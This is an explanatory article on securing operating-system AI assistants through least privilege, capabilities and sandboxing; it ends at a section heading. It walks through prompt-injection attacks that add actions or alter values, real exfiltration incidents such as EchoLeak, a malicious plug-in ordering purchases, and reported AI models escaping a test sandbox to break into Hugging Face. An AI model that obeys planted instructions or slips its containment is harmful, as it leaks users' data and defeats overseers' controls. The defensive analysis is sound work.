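# Least privilege and capability-based design for operating-system AI assistants

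## How an assistant built into an operating system can be turned against its user

An operating-system assistant is an AI agent that ships with a computer or phone, or has deep access to one, and can act across the user's files, applications and settings. For tasks such as finding a receipt or booking a train, it needs to read mail, documents and often the screen, and to be able to send, delete and buy. Other people wrote much of what it reads. In an attack called prompt injection, someone puts text in an email or shared file that can sometimes make the assistant do what the attacker wants, using the user's permissions. Nobody has found a reliable way to prevent this, so many researchers now study how to limit the damage. Much of their work draws on ideas about computer protection from the 1960s and 1970s.

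### The agent loop

The assistant is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text (and now usually images) and produces text. The model cannot open a file or send an email itself. Ordinary software around it provides tools, which are named functions such as "read file" or "send email". The model requests one by writing out its name and the values to use, which is known as a tool call. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that work on a person's behalf by calling tools repeatedly in a loop.

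One small errand is enough to show the loop at work. It comes from researchers at Google DeepMind, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, uses it to explain their work. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's email address and the document's name are both in the meeting notes. The assistant then goes through something like the following steps:

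1. The software passes the model the user's request, along with descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model writes a tool call to find the notes. The software runs it and adds the contents of the notes to the text the model already has.
3. The model picks out the document's name and Bob's address, and writes a call to fetch the document from the user's drive.
4. The software fetches the document and adds the result to the text.
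5. The model writes a call to email the document to the address from the notes. The software sends it, and the model tells the user that the job is done.

No programmer wrote that sequence. The model produced it from the request and from whatever came back at each step.

An attacker might be able to edit the notes file, for example if it is a document shared with everyone who was at the meeting. At step 2, the attacker's words would then join the user's request in a single stream of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Willison calls this mixing the "original sin" of language models. He named the attack "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

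Conventional computers can partly prevent this kind of confusion. The operating system can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but never both, so the processor won't run anything that arrived as data. A language model has no equivalent marking to separate instructions from data. Developers train models to rank instructions by source, with the system's first, the user's second and text from tools last, but Christodorescu and colleagues class these methods as best-effort heuristics. A trained preference holds only with some probability, and an attacker can keep searching for wording, an image or a sound on which it fails.

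Useful agents routinely follow text they find in files, so forbidding the model to do this would make it less useful. To use a tool, for example, the model has to follow the tool's documentation, which is outside text. An agent summarising a software bug report may find that the bug depends on another one, and a good summary would cover both. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish an attack from a helpful adjustment by who supplied the text and how far it shifts the task. It is hard to establish who supplied a text from its words alone.

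### Adding an action and changing a value

An attacker who can edit the notes can use them in two different ways. One is to add an action, for example by writing a line that tells the assistant to also search the mailbox for password-reset messages and forward them to an outside address. The user never asked for this, and the assistant makes tool calls unrelated to the errand.

Such attacks have worked on real products. In one of eleven cases that Christodorescu and colleagues collected, an attacker sent a message containing a hidden prompt to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. When the user asked about the message, the prompt made Copilot search for sensitive material and encode it in a harmless-looking link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. In another case, a web page led an agent to press a button that secretly copied a malicious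 command to the clipboard, then to open a terminal and paste the command.

The attacker's other option is to leave the errand alone and change a value in it, such as Bob's address. The assistant finds the notes, fetches the right document and sends one email, as the user wanted, but the email goes to the attacker. If the attacker changes the document's name instead, the real Bob receives the salary spreadsheet. The attacker might plant an instruction ("Bob has moved to a new address") or simply overwrite the address, in which case the file contains no instruction for a model to obey or a filter to catch. A careful human secretary would probably send the document to the wrong place as well. Christodorescu and colleagues think this follows from first principles. If a model is to act on data, the data must influence what it does, so an outsider can poison the values in a tool call even when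 the model ignores every planted instruction.

Programmers distinguish control flow, the choice and order of actions, from data flow, the movement of values into those actions. Adding an action corrupts the control flow, and changing an address corrupts the data flow. A defence can protect one and leave the other open. For example, dual-model isolation, in which the planning model never sees the notes, blocks the added action but lets the false address through.

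### Least privilege and ambient authority

If an attacker could take control of the model at any time, it makes sense to restrict what the model can do. The classic statement of this idea is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists eight design principles for systems that several people share. One is least privilege: every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the harm from an accident or error. For example, a calculator that cannot read the address book will not leak it, even if the calculator has bugs. Least privilege also leaves fewer programs to inspect after something goes wrong.

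Three of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles come up repeatedly in work on assistants. Systems should refuse access unless something expressly permits it, because people quickly notice a mistaken refusal but may miss a mistaken permission. Systems should also check every access to every object. Finally, protection should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that users will make errors if they have to translate their protection needs into a very different specification language. The person setting an assistant's limits is often a user with no security training.

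Desktop computers have traditionally fallen well short of least privilege. A word processor that a user opens to edit one letter can also open every other file in that user's account. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, defined as "authority that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". On Unix, for example, a program requests a file by name without presenting any credentials, and the system grants or refuses the request based on the account the program runs in.

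An assistant that runs in the user's account, with mail and browser already logged in, has ambient authority over nearly everything the user owns. Companies that sell agents now acknowledge this problem. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for businesses, says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what anyone has authorised it to do there.

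### The confused deputy

Ambient authority is especially harmful when a program works for more than one party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had a licence to write in that directory, and the billing records were lost.

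Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds all of them inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file, but other files in the directory were sensitive too, and some users had legitimate reasons to write there. Tymshare added a command that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. The underlying problem was that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to keep them apart.

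The assistant with the meeting notes is in a similar position. Its authority to send mail comes from the user, but the address comes from a file that the attacker has edited, and the request to send doesn't record that the two came from different sources.

### Access lists and capabilities

Hardy's solution was to have a program present a capability when it asks to use something. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves whoever presents it may use the object it names. Most computers instead protect a file with an access control list, a list of the people or accounts allowed to use it. On a family computer, the list might let the parents' accounts open the tax folder, and then any program running in a parent's account can open it too. With capabilities, a tax program would receive a reference to this year's return and could open nothing else.

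For the compiler, the user passes the output file itself instead of just its name. The UT Austin lecture *The Confused Deputy* shows how to do this with ordinary Unix features. A launcher program opens the debugging file and gives the compiler the open file. A user without access to the billing file cannot pass it to the compiler, so the trick fails without a specific rule for billing files.

A table with a row for each user and a column for each file can represent both access lists, which are its columns, and sets of capabilities, which are its rows, but it doesn't show how permissions change. Miller and colleagues therefore call the idea that the two are equivalent the Equivalence Myth. In practice, somebody has to maintain an access list, so it names things that last, such as user accounts. Capabilities can belong to a single running copy of a program, which may exist for a few seconds,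 and least privilege requires control that fine.

An owner can take back access granted through a capability, despite an old objection that this is impossible. The owner hands out a go-between that passes requests on to the file, and can switch the go-between off later. Most capability systems also limit how capabilities spread, which answers another old objection, that they spread out of control. A program can pass a capability only to something it already has a capability to reach, and the system keeps capabilities apart from ordinary data, so a program cannot copy one into a document for others to find.

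Capabilities would help the assistant with part of its errand. It could receive the notes file and no other notes. The address is harder, since it exists only as text in a file that the attacker can edit. Something has to turn that text into permission to send, and if the assistant does this from the notes alone, the attacker's address will get the permission as easily as Bob's. (CaMeL, the DeepMind system that Willison writes about, takes on this problem with tags recording where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Its designers call the tags "capabilities" too, but a data tag is a different thing from Hardy's ticket.)

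### Why the right permissions are hard to know in advance

Least privilege depends on someone knowing what a job requires. This is reasonable for a phone app, which does a fixed set of things. Its developer chooses permissions from a list, and anyone who doubts the choice can analyse the code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed program to analyse, and its developer can't know in advance what a user will ask it to do. In practice, agents often get access to every tool, whatever the task.

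In one example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a project-hosting service, that the work is finished. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but access nothing else in GitLab or the browser session. Nobody could have written this policy before the user made the request. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue, and the permissions have to change. Wiping the agent's memory and starting again is secure but discards what it has learned. Extending its permissions as it works means making a security decision when the model's input already contains text from strangers.

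The errand for Bob is harder to secure in one respect, because the document's name and the address appear only in the notes file when the user makes the request. The system can grant broad permissions at the start (any document, any recipient), but these are broad enough for an attack. Or it can read the notes first and grant narrow permissions based on them, but then an attacker can change what the assistant may do by editing the notes. Most of the proposed designs are attempts to avoid both problems.

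Some doubt that least privilege is the right target when several agents work together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that permissions which look harmless one at a time can combine across agents. For example, if one agent can read private files and write to a shared folder, and another can read that folder and send mail, together they can leak a private file that neither could leak alone. Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence which others, through shared resources or direct messages, and reviewing what they can do together. The theory includes a worked example but has not been tested against real attacks, and Parisel offers it as an addition to ordinary access control.

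### Two rules of thumb for dangerous combinations

Developers who cannot work out exact permissions can at least avoid the most dangerous combinations. In June 2025, Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* described one such combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can steal data from an agent with all three by planting instructions in the untrusted content that tell it to send the data out. The agent can do this by email, or just by loading an image from a web address that contains the stolen text. Vendors have usually fixed such holes promptly by closing the particular channel, but Willison warns that they cannot protect users who combine tools themselves. He thinks those users can stay safe only by avoiding the combination. An operating-system assistant has all three capabilities almost by definition,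 and the errand for Bob uses all of them.

In October 2025 Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule and widened it. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only with approval from a person or some other reliable check. The errand for Bob could be made to comply in several ways. The assistant could read only notes from people the user trusts, or work without access to private documents, though that would largely defeat the purpose. It could also send mail freely to known recipients but ask before sending to anyone else.

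"Changing state" covers actions the trifecta leaves out, such as deleting files, and Willison welcomed the addition in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). However, Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe if no private data was involved. In a correction he quoted in a discussion of the article, Willison objected that this combination can still do harm. Meta concedes that a compliant design can fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it, and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. For an operating-system assistant, the rule mostly shows how often someone would have to supervise, and gives little help in identifying which emails are malicious.

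### What the two main tests measure

Claims about defences usually rest on test scores, and for the designs discussed here those scores most often come from AgentDojo. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace with mail and calendar, a bank, a travel agency and the chat service Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairs every task with every goal in the same setting, which gives 629 security cases. In one case, the user asks how many appointments there are today, while text planted in the data tells the agent to send a security code to the attacker. Ordinary code then inspects the mailbox or bank account, because a model acting as judge might itself be misled by the planted text. The test measures the share of user tasks completed without an attack (utility), the share completed under attack, and the share of cases in which the attacker's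 goal was met (attack success rate). The test has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairs. The sample attacker goals printed in the 2024 paper all call for an added action rather than a changed value in an action the user wanted, so a low attack success rate may not show that a design prevents such changes.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures whether an agent can operate a computer, and its tests include no attacker. It sets 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop, with programs such as the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird mail client and LibreOffice. The agent receives screenshots, sometimes with a text description of the windows, and replies with clicks and keystrokes. A script written for each task checks the result. In 2024 people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model 12%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified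 Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86% in August 2026, working from the screen alone. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a much harder successor, reports an average of more than 250 agent steps per task, up from fewer than 30. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page gives a median of about 1.6 hours per task for a skilled person. Claude Opus 5 fully completed 31% of these tasks in a run by one of the benchmark's co-authors, according to Steel.dev's leaderboard.

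### The main positions

People who build and study these assistants disagree about where the limits should go. They also disagree about whether limits designed for tool calls work for an assistant that clicks and types, about who should write the rules, and about how much the published scores prove. Christodorescu and colleagues expect to need several layers at once, but each of the following positions has its own advocates and its own costs:

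- Leave the assistant its broad access and guard it, by training the model to resist planted instructions, filtering what it reads and asking the user to confirm risky steps.
- Contain the assistant from outside with the operating system's own accounts, sandboxes and permissions, so that a hijacked assistant can reach only part of the machine.
- Hand the assistant only the capabilities that a task needs, in some designs by deriving a fresh set of permissions from each request.
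- Separate the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted content, so that nothing in the notes can add an action.
- Label every piece of data by its secrecy and trustworthiness, carry the labels through each step, and check them before anything leaves the machine, so that a false address for Bob gets caught at the moment of sending.

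## Broad access guarded by trained models, filters and confirmations

The simplest way to protect an operating-system assistant is to let it keep its broad access and use training, filters and confirmations to make it hard to fool. This does little to limit the harm from a successful attack, so whether the approach works depends on how often attacks succeed.

### The case for broad access

People often want to hand over tasks they haven't thought through. Someone might ask an assistant to arrange a trip to Lisbon without knowing which files and websites it will need. If the assistant then reads that the airline has cancelled the flight, it has to change its plan. Designs that fix the plan or the permissions early can handle these situations badly, and in tests they fail or refuse some legitimate tasks.

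Broad access also works with existing software. Deutscher (2026), in *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini’s Mac app*, gives the example of a designer who uploads a sketch of a vehicle and asks Google's Gemini assistant to turn it into a three-dimensional animation. Gemini finds a suitable program on the Mac, makes a plan and carries it out. Such jobs can take dozens of actions. The animation program's makers don't have to describe its functions or label its data, because Gemini uses menus and buttons as a person would.

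A trained model can also take meaning into account, which fixed rules do poorly. In the errand for Bob, a capable model might notice that the address in the notes is not the one Bob has always written from, and ask about it.

Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, a help page, compares prompt injection to malware and phishing. Nobody has eliminated phishing, but people still use email because filters and warnings keep the losses tolerable. If prompt injection is a similar problem, the sensible goal is to make successful attacks rare, and it would be odd to give up most of an assistant's usefulness to try to prevent them all.

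### How training and detectors work

Developers typically train a model to resist injection by giving it simulated tasks in which a web page or message contains a planted instruction. They reward the model when it finishes the user's task without obeying that instruction. A detector is usually a second, smaller model that reads incoming content and estimates how likely it is to contain an attack. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software can remove the content, warn the main model or stop the task.

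Anthropic published figures in late 2025 for its Claude browser extension that separate the contribution of the model from that of the protections around it. A browser agent makes an attractive target, partly because it can do so much: Anthropic mentions filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files. The company built an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques already known to work, and gave it 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic reported these shares of attacks succeeding:

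| Model | Model alone | With original safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to the stronger Opus 4.5 cut the attack success rate from 13.8% to 8.0%, while keeping Sonnet 4.5 and adding the improved safeguards cut it to 1.9%. The original safeguards barely helped Opus 4.5, so knowing that a product has safeguards is of little use without knowing how well they performed.

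Models have improved a good deal since then. In Anthropic's safety tests for agents, Claude Opus 5 improved most over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in resisting prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026) reports that no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

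These are the best results for this position, and they are impressive, but zero successes in 129 scenarios doesn't establish a rate of zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers would try, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes one time in twenty, and attackers don't choose at random.

Other companies give outsiders less evidence to judge by. Google says it trained its Gemini 3.5 Flash model specifically against prompt injection, but The Next Web pointed out in *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* (2026) that the company had published no research to support this, nor any results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to Bonggolto, in *Google’s new model stops Gemini from going rogue in Chrome*, Google does offer up to $20,000 to researchers who get past the protections on the agent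 in its Chrome browser, which combine threat detection with user confirmations.

### What detectors cost

A stricter detector catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless content. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless items and an assistant reads 300 emails, pages and files a day, the user gets about three false alarms a day. If one item in 100,000 contains an attack, there will be roughly a thousand false alarms for each attack, and a user who learns to dismiss them will probably dismiss the real alarm too.

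Filters for other dangers have the same drawback in shipped products. Anthropic sells one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers, with stricter filters on Fable for subjects such as hacking. In its *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a wide safety margin and that Fable's filters will keep blocking some harmless requests. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) calculates that the filters lower Fable's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points, lost on tasks unrelated to hacking.

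Some of Anthropic's filters pass a suspicious request to a different model instead of refusing it, and paddo reports that every successful attack in the company's own evaluations ran on that fallback model. An attacker may therefore benefit from setting off the filter.

### Gemini on the Mac

Google's computer-use feature for the Mac is a current example of the whole approach. Google announced it on 19 November 2026 in *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026). At launch, only paying subscribers in the United States could use it. The user types "@Computer use" in a request to Gemini and describes the job. Gemini can then read local files, open websites, press buttons, fill in forms and move information between applications.

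Google gives the user several controls:

- The user chooses which applications Gemini may operate.
- Gemini works in a separate background window, so the user can keep using the mouse and keyboard. A preview pane in the chat shows each step as it happens.
- The user can pause the work, or give Gemini feedback in the middle of a task.
- Gemini has to ask for explicit approval before important actions, as Nicolas (2026), in *Google Gemini*, reports.

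The choice of applications is the only control here that would still hold if an attacker took over the model completely. If Gemini may operate only the calendar and a spreadsheet program, it cannot use a mail program to send anything. But many useful jobs need a browser or a mail program, and either one gives Gemini access to a great deal. The background window is mainly a convenience and adds little protection, because Gemini still works with the user's real files and accounts inside it.

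For the errand for Bob, the user would have to let Gemini operate the notes application, the document folder and the mail program. Gemini would open the notes, read the address the attacker had planted, and fill in a message. The live preview would show an ordinary email with the right document attached. If Google counts sending an email as an important action, Gemini would then ask for approval, giving the user one chance to notice that the address isn't Bob's. The preview would probably work better against an added action, such as a search for password-reset messages, because the user would see Gemini doing something unrelated to the errand. But it works only if the user is watching, and Google promotes the background window as a way to do other things while Gemini works.

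Users can also turn off some confirmations. According to Cross (2026), in *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control*, an "Always allow" permission carries over to later tasks, so Gemini's access tends to grow over time without further confirmation. Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists a similar "Always allow" setting for letting Gemini read and operate other apps' screens on phones. A permission that remains in force after its task ends is ambient authority of the kind that Miller and colleagues described. For example, a permission granted for tidying up a spreadsheet could still apply a week later, when Gemini opens a stranger's document.

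Google is open about the dangers. Cross reports these warnings from its documentation:

- Gemini can read multi-factor authentication codes, the one-time codes that protect an account when someone has stolen its password.
- Instructions planted in one application could cause actions in any other application that Gemini may operate.
- Code editors and developer tools carry a higher risk, because an attack there could run commands or change files.

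Gemini backs up files during a task, but the backups expire within 24 hours or when the user enters a new prompt. A user who discovers damage two days later may have no backup to restore.

In its documentation for developers who build on the same capability, Google goes further. It calls computer use a preview that may contain security vulnerabilities, recommends close supervision for important tasks, and advises against using it where sensitive data is involved or where a serious error couldn't be corrected. That is prudent advice, but it rules out much of what people want from an assistant with access to their mail and files. (Apple, meanwhile, is tightening the permissions that Mac applications need before they can control one another.)

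### Why a 99% detection rate is weak against retries

A detector that catches 99% of attacks can still fail to protect a file, because an attacker needs only one success and can usually try again. The same detection rate would be excellent for a spam filter, since letting through one unwanted advertisement in a hundred does little harm.

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others. The chance that all of *n* attempts fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

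1 − 0.99ⁿ

The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 9.6% after ten attempts, 50% after 69, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. Emails cost almost nothing to send, and they don't all have to go to one person. The same message sent to 100,000 users of the same assistant would succeed against about a thousand of them.

A second detector helps only by catching attacks that the first one misses. If two detectors each caught 99% of attacks and their errors were unrelated, one attack in 10,000 would pass both, and an attacker making 100 attempts would have about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once. If both were trained on similar known attacks, they will tend to miss the same new ones, and the second may add very little. A human check is valuable partly because people make different mistakes from models, although people who face many prompts tend to stop reading them.

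Real attempts aren't independent, so their success rates can differ substantially from the formula's predictions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's tests of Opus 4.5, in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts 38% success after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Retrying still made success much more likely, but by less than the formula predicts, presumably because almost every attack fails in some situations, while attacks soon succeed in others.

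It therefore matters whether a percentage counts single attempts or repeated ones. The 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, in the table above, is the share of individual attacks that succeeded. An attacker with 100 attempts could have a far higher chance of success. The 2.0% for Opus 5 already allows for 15 attempts, so it is a much stronger result than a direct comparison with the 1.4% suggests. If attempts are independent, it corresponds to about 0.13% per attempt, and an attacker would need around 500 attempts for an even chance of success, compared with 69 against the 99% detector.

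Defenders can make retrying harder. A company that sees the same sender trip its detectors fifty times can block the sender and train the next version of the detector on the failed attempts. But an attacker can subscribe to the same assistant and practise on it privately, so the victim may receive only the attack that works.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The calculation so far assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but a more capable attacker studies the defence and adapts the attack to it. In October 2025, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested such attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). They targeted twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to talk a model out of its rules. Attacks designed for each defence succeeded more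 than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the original evaluations of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

The original reports may have been honest. Researchers often test a new defence on a fixed collection of old attacks, and a defence can learn to recognise those attacks without becoming much harder to fool in general. A low attack success rate therefore means little to buyers unless the testers tried hard to break that particular defence.

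The newer company figures partly answer this objection. Anthropic's browser test used an adaptive attacker, and only 1.4% to 2.4% of its attacks succeeded against the improved safeguards. But the attacker combined techniques already known to work, and Anthropic built both the attacker and the defence. Nasr and colleagues' findings suggest that an outsider looking for a new technique might succeed more often.

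Results also vary widely with the assistant's task. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An operating-system assistant is much closer to the second setting. Opus 5 has improved on these results, but about five months of progress in one company's models is a short record to rely on when giving an assistant access to someone's whole computer.

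According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Cases from assistants in use

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the clearest example. In one attack that Christodorescu and colleagues describe, the victim had to click a link before any data leaked, but later attacks needed no click. Komando (2026), in *AI apps want the keys to your computer*, warned general readers about research in which invisible text made Copilot send private files to a stranger without any action by the user.

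The best-known attack of this type is EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Security made public in June 2025. An attacker only had to send the victim an email. When the victim later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot could retrieve that email while searching the mail, chats and documents the victim could open, and then leak other information it had found. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

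Attacks can also come through add-ons. In a Search Engine Journal article about Gemini's new feature, Roger Montti quotes a user of Anthropic's Claude who found a malicious "skill", a kind of plug-in, connected to the assistant. It contained instructions for Claude to try to buy gift accounts using payment details stored on the computer. A confirmation before every purchase would be a good defence here, because purchases are rare and a user would probably recognise one they hadn't asked for.

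Whatever the cause of a flaw, users of an assistant with broad access remain exposed until the company fixes it. On 22 September 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* that Muse, Meta's recently launched personal agent, had a security flaw. Meta knew about it but had not yet commented or released a patch. Deutscher notes that the Mac version can work with local applications and data.

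Confirmations would have done little against EchoLeak. The attack used only searching and answering, which Copilot routinely does without asking the user, and an assistant that asked before every search would be nearly useless. But Copilot could leak only documents it could open, and an operating system can restrict which documents Copilot can open without relying on the model's judgement.

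## Containing the assistant with operating-system accounts, sandboxes and permissions

Operating systems have long used account permissions to keep people who share a computer out of one another's files, whether or not those people are honest. Supporters of containment want to treat an assistant the same way, as an untrusted user with its own account. A planted instruction may still cause the model to request the tax folder, but the operating system blocks the request because the assistant's account doesn't have permission to open that folder.

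In outline, a program can't read the disk itself, so it must request files from the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks the program's account against the file's access list, then either opens the file or returns an error. Nothing the model has read or written affects the decision, so an attacker gains very little by retrying. Enough attempts will usually get past a detector, but every request for an unshared folder will return the same error, provided that the kernel has no exploitable flaw and nobody has shared the folder by mistake.

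A separate account also makes it possible to find out afterwards who did what. If an assistant deletes a file while running in the user's account, the logs typically show that the user deleted it. *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a Microsoft support page for Windows, lists three security goals, one of which is that people should be able to observe an agent's actions and distinguish them from the user's. The page also assumes that agents are as open to attack as any other user or program, so Windows has to be able to contain them.

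### Agent accounts and the agent workspace

Microsoft designed its first version of this for Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls in the user's applications. In October 2025 Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) set out four principles for agents of this kind:

- An agent has its own account, so that Windows can apply different rules to it.
- It starts with few permissions and gets only the resources that the user expressly grants, and the user can take them back.
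- A trusted source has to sign the agent's software, so that Windows can block an agent that turns out to be malicious or badly behaved.
- Agents collect and process data only for clearly defined purposes.

The first two provide most of the protection against prompt injection. A signature helps against a fake assistant, but not in the errand for Bob, where a genuine assistant has read a file containing malicious instructions.

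An administrator has to turn on the feature, which is off by default, and the setting then applies to everyone who uses the PC. Windows creates a workspace for the agent and a standard account, which has no administrator rights. The workspace is a second Windows session with its own desktop, which runs alongside the user's and limits what the agent can see of the user's desktop. Because Windows treats the agent as a second user, people who try to shut down their PC may get a warning that someone else is still using it, which Microsoft lists as a known problem.

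The agent's account can be given access to only six folders in the user's own directory: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. At first, turning on the setting let agents read and write in all six. In preview versions from December 2025, the user chooses for each agent whether to always allow access, decide each time or refuse it. The agent can also open any folder that all accounts on the PC can open and run any application installed for all users.

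This stops a hijacked agent from reading other programs' settings and the saved passwords and logins that browsers usually keep in the user's directory, outside the six folders. But the agent can still read Documents, where many people keep their tax returns, contracts and medical letters. Permanent access to six folders as a group falls well short of Microsoft's own aim that agents' privileges be "granular, specific and time bound".

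A hijacked agent with write access to the user's desktop could also replace a document there with a malicious file of the same name. When the user opens it, any code inside runs in the user's own account, with access to everything the agent couldn't reach. Antivirus software might catch the file, but the account boundary wouldn't stop the code, because it is running as the user.

### Execution Containers and stronger boundaries

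The agent workspace suits a single assistant that works through ordinary applications. Other agents mostly write and run code, and may need tighter network limits or a faster start. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) announced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a toolkit for setting such limits. The developer writes a policy that declares what the agent's code may use, and Windows enforces it while the code runs. The same kind of policy can apply to several types of boundary.

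Process isolation is the lightest option. Suppose an agent writes a short program to rename a thousand photographs. Windows can run that program in its own process, which can open only the photo folder and can't connect to any website. If a planted instruction has led the agent to add a line that uploads the user's contacts, that line fails. The program still runs within the user's environment, which keeps it fast. GitHub's Copilot command-line tool uses process isolation for code that its model generates.

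Session isolation goes further by giving the agent a distinct account and a Windows session apart from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices. A separate clipboard stops the agent from reading passwords and bank details the user has copied, or from leaving something harmful there for the user to paste. Separate input stops it from typing into the user's windows, and a separate desktop stops it from drawing a false password box over them. The account may be local to the PC or come from Entra, Microsoft's identity service for businesses, and Windows attributes everything the agent does to that account.

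Processes and sessions still share one Windows kernel. If an agent finds a flaw in the kernel, the boundary between them may not hold. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a smaller program called a hypervisor uses the processor's hardware to isolate the virtual machine from the rest of the computer. Microsoft plans to add micro-virtual machines, which are light enough to start quickly and run in large numbers, for agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted code. To justify the plan, it cites research showing that language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes, which are restricted environments like these.

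At least one serious escape has occurred outside the research literature. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models exploited a vulnerability to get internet access and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*, adds that the test ran without some of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. The models were also supposed to be hacking, unlike an assistant asked to post a document. Still, a hijacked assistant might try the same thing, and models are becoming more skilled at it.

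| Boundary | What it separates from the agent | What the agent can still reach | State of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent workspace | The user's desktop session and most of the user's directory | Six folders, if the user allows it, and applications installed for everyone | Preview in December 2025 |
| Process isolation | Files and network addresses outside the policy | The user's environment, within the policy | Generally available in October 2026 |
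| Session isolation | The user's desktop, clipboard and input devices | Resources that the policy allows | Announced in June 2026, at first without an interactive desktop |
| Micro-virtual machine | The PC's own Windows kernel | Whatever the user or developer shares with it | Planned in June 2026 |
| Cloud PC (Windows 365 for Agents) | The user's whole computer | Online accounts and data that the agent may use | Generally available by June 2026 |

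MXC left preview on 7 October 2026. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) describes a stable toolkit for three programming environments that lets developers declare access to files, the network, other processes and the user interface. It also cautions that the claims about what MXC enforces come from Microsoft itself. In *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, Millward (2026) reports that policies for companies to manage the process containers through Intune, Microsoft's device management tool, were due "soon".

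The part that has clearly shipped is a toolkit, which benefits Windows users only if the maker of their assistant has adopted it and written a sensible policy. A session without an interactive desktop also has limited use for an assistant that works by clicking. Microsoft's June announcement contains no figures for attacks stopped or tasks lost, so nobody can compare MXC with the attack success rates that Anthropic publishes for its models.

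### Apple's permissions for Mac applications

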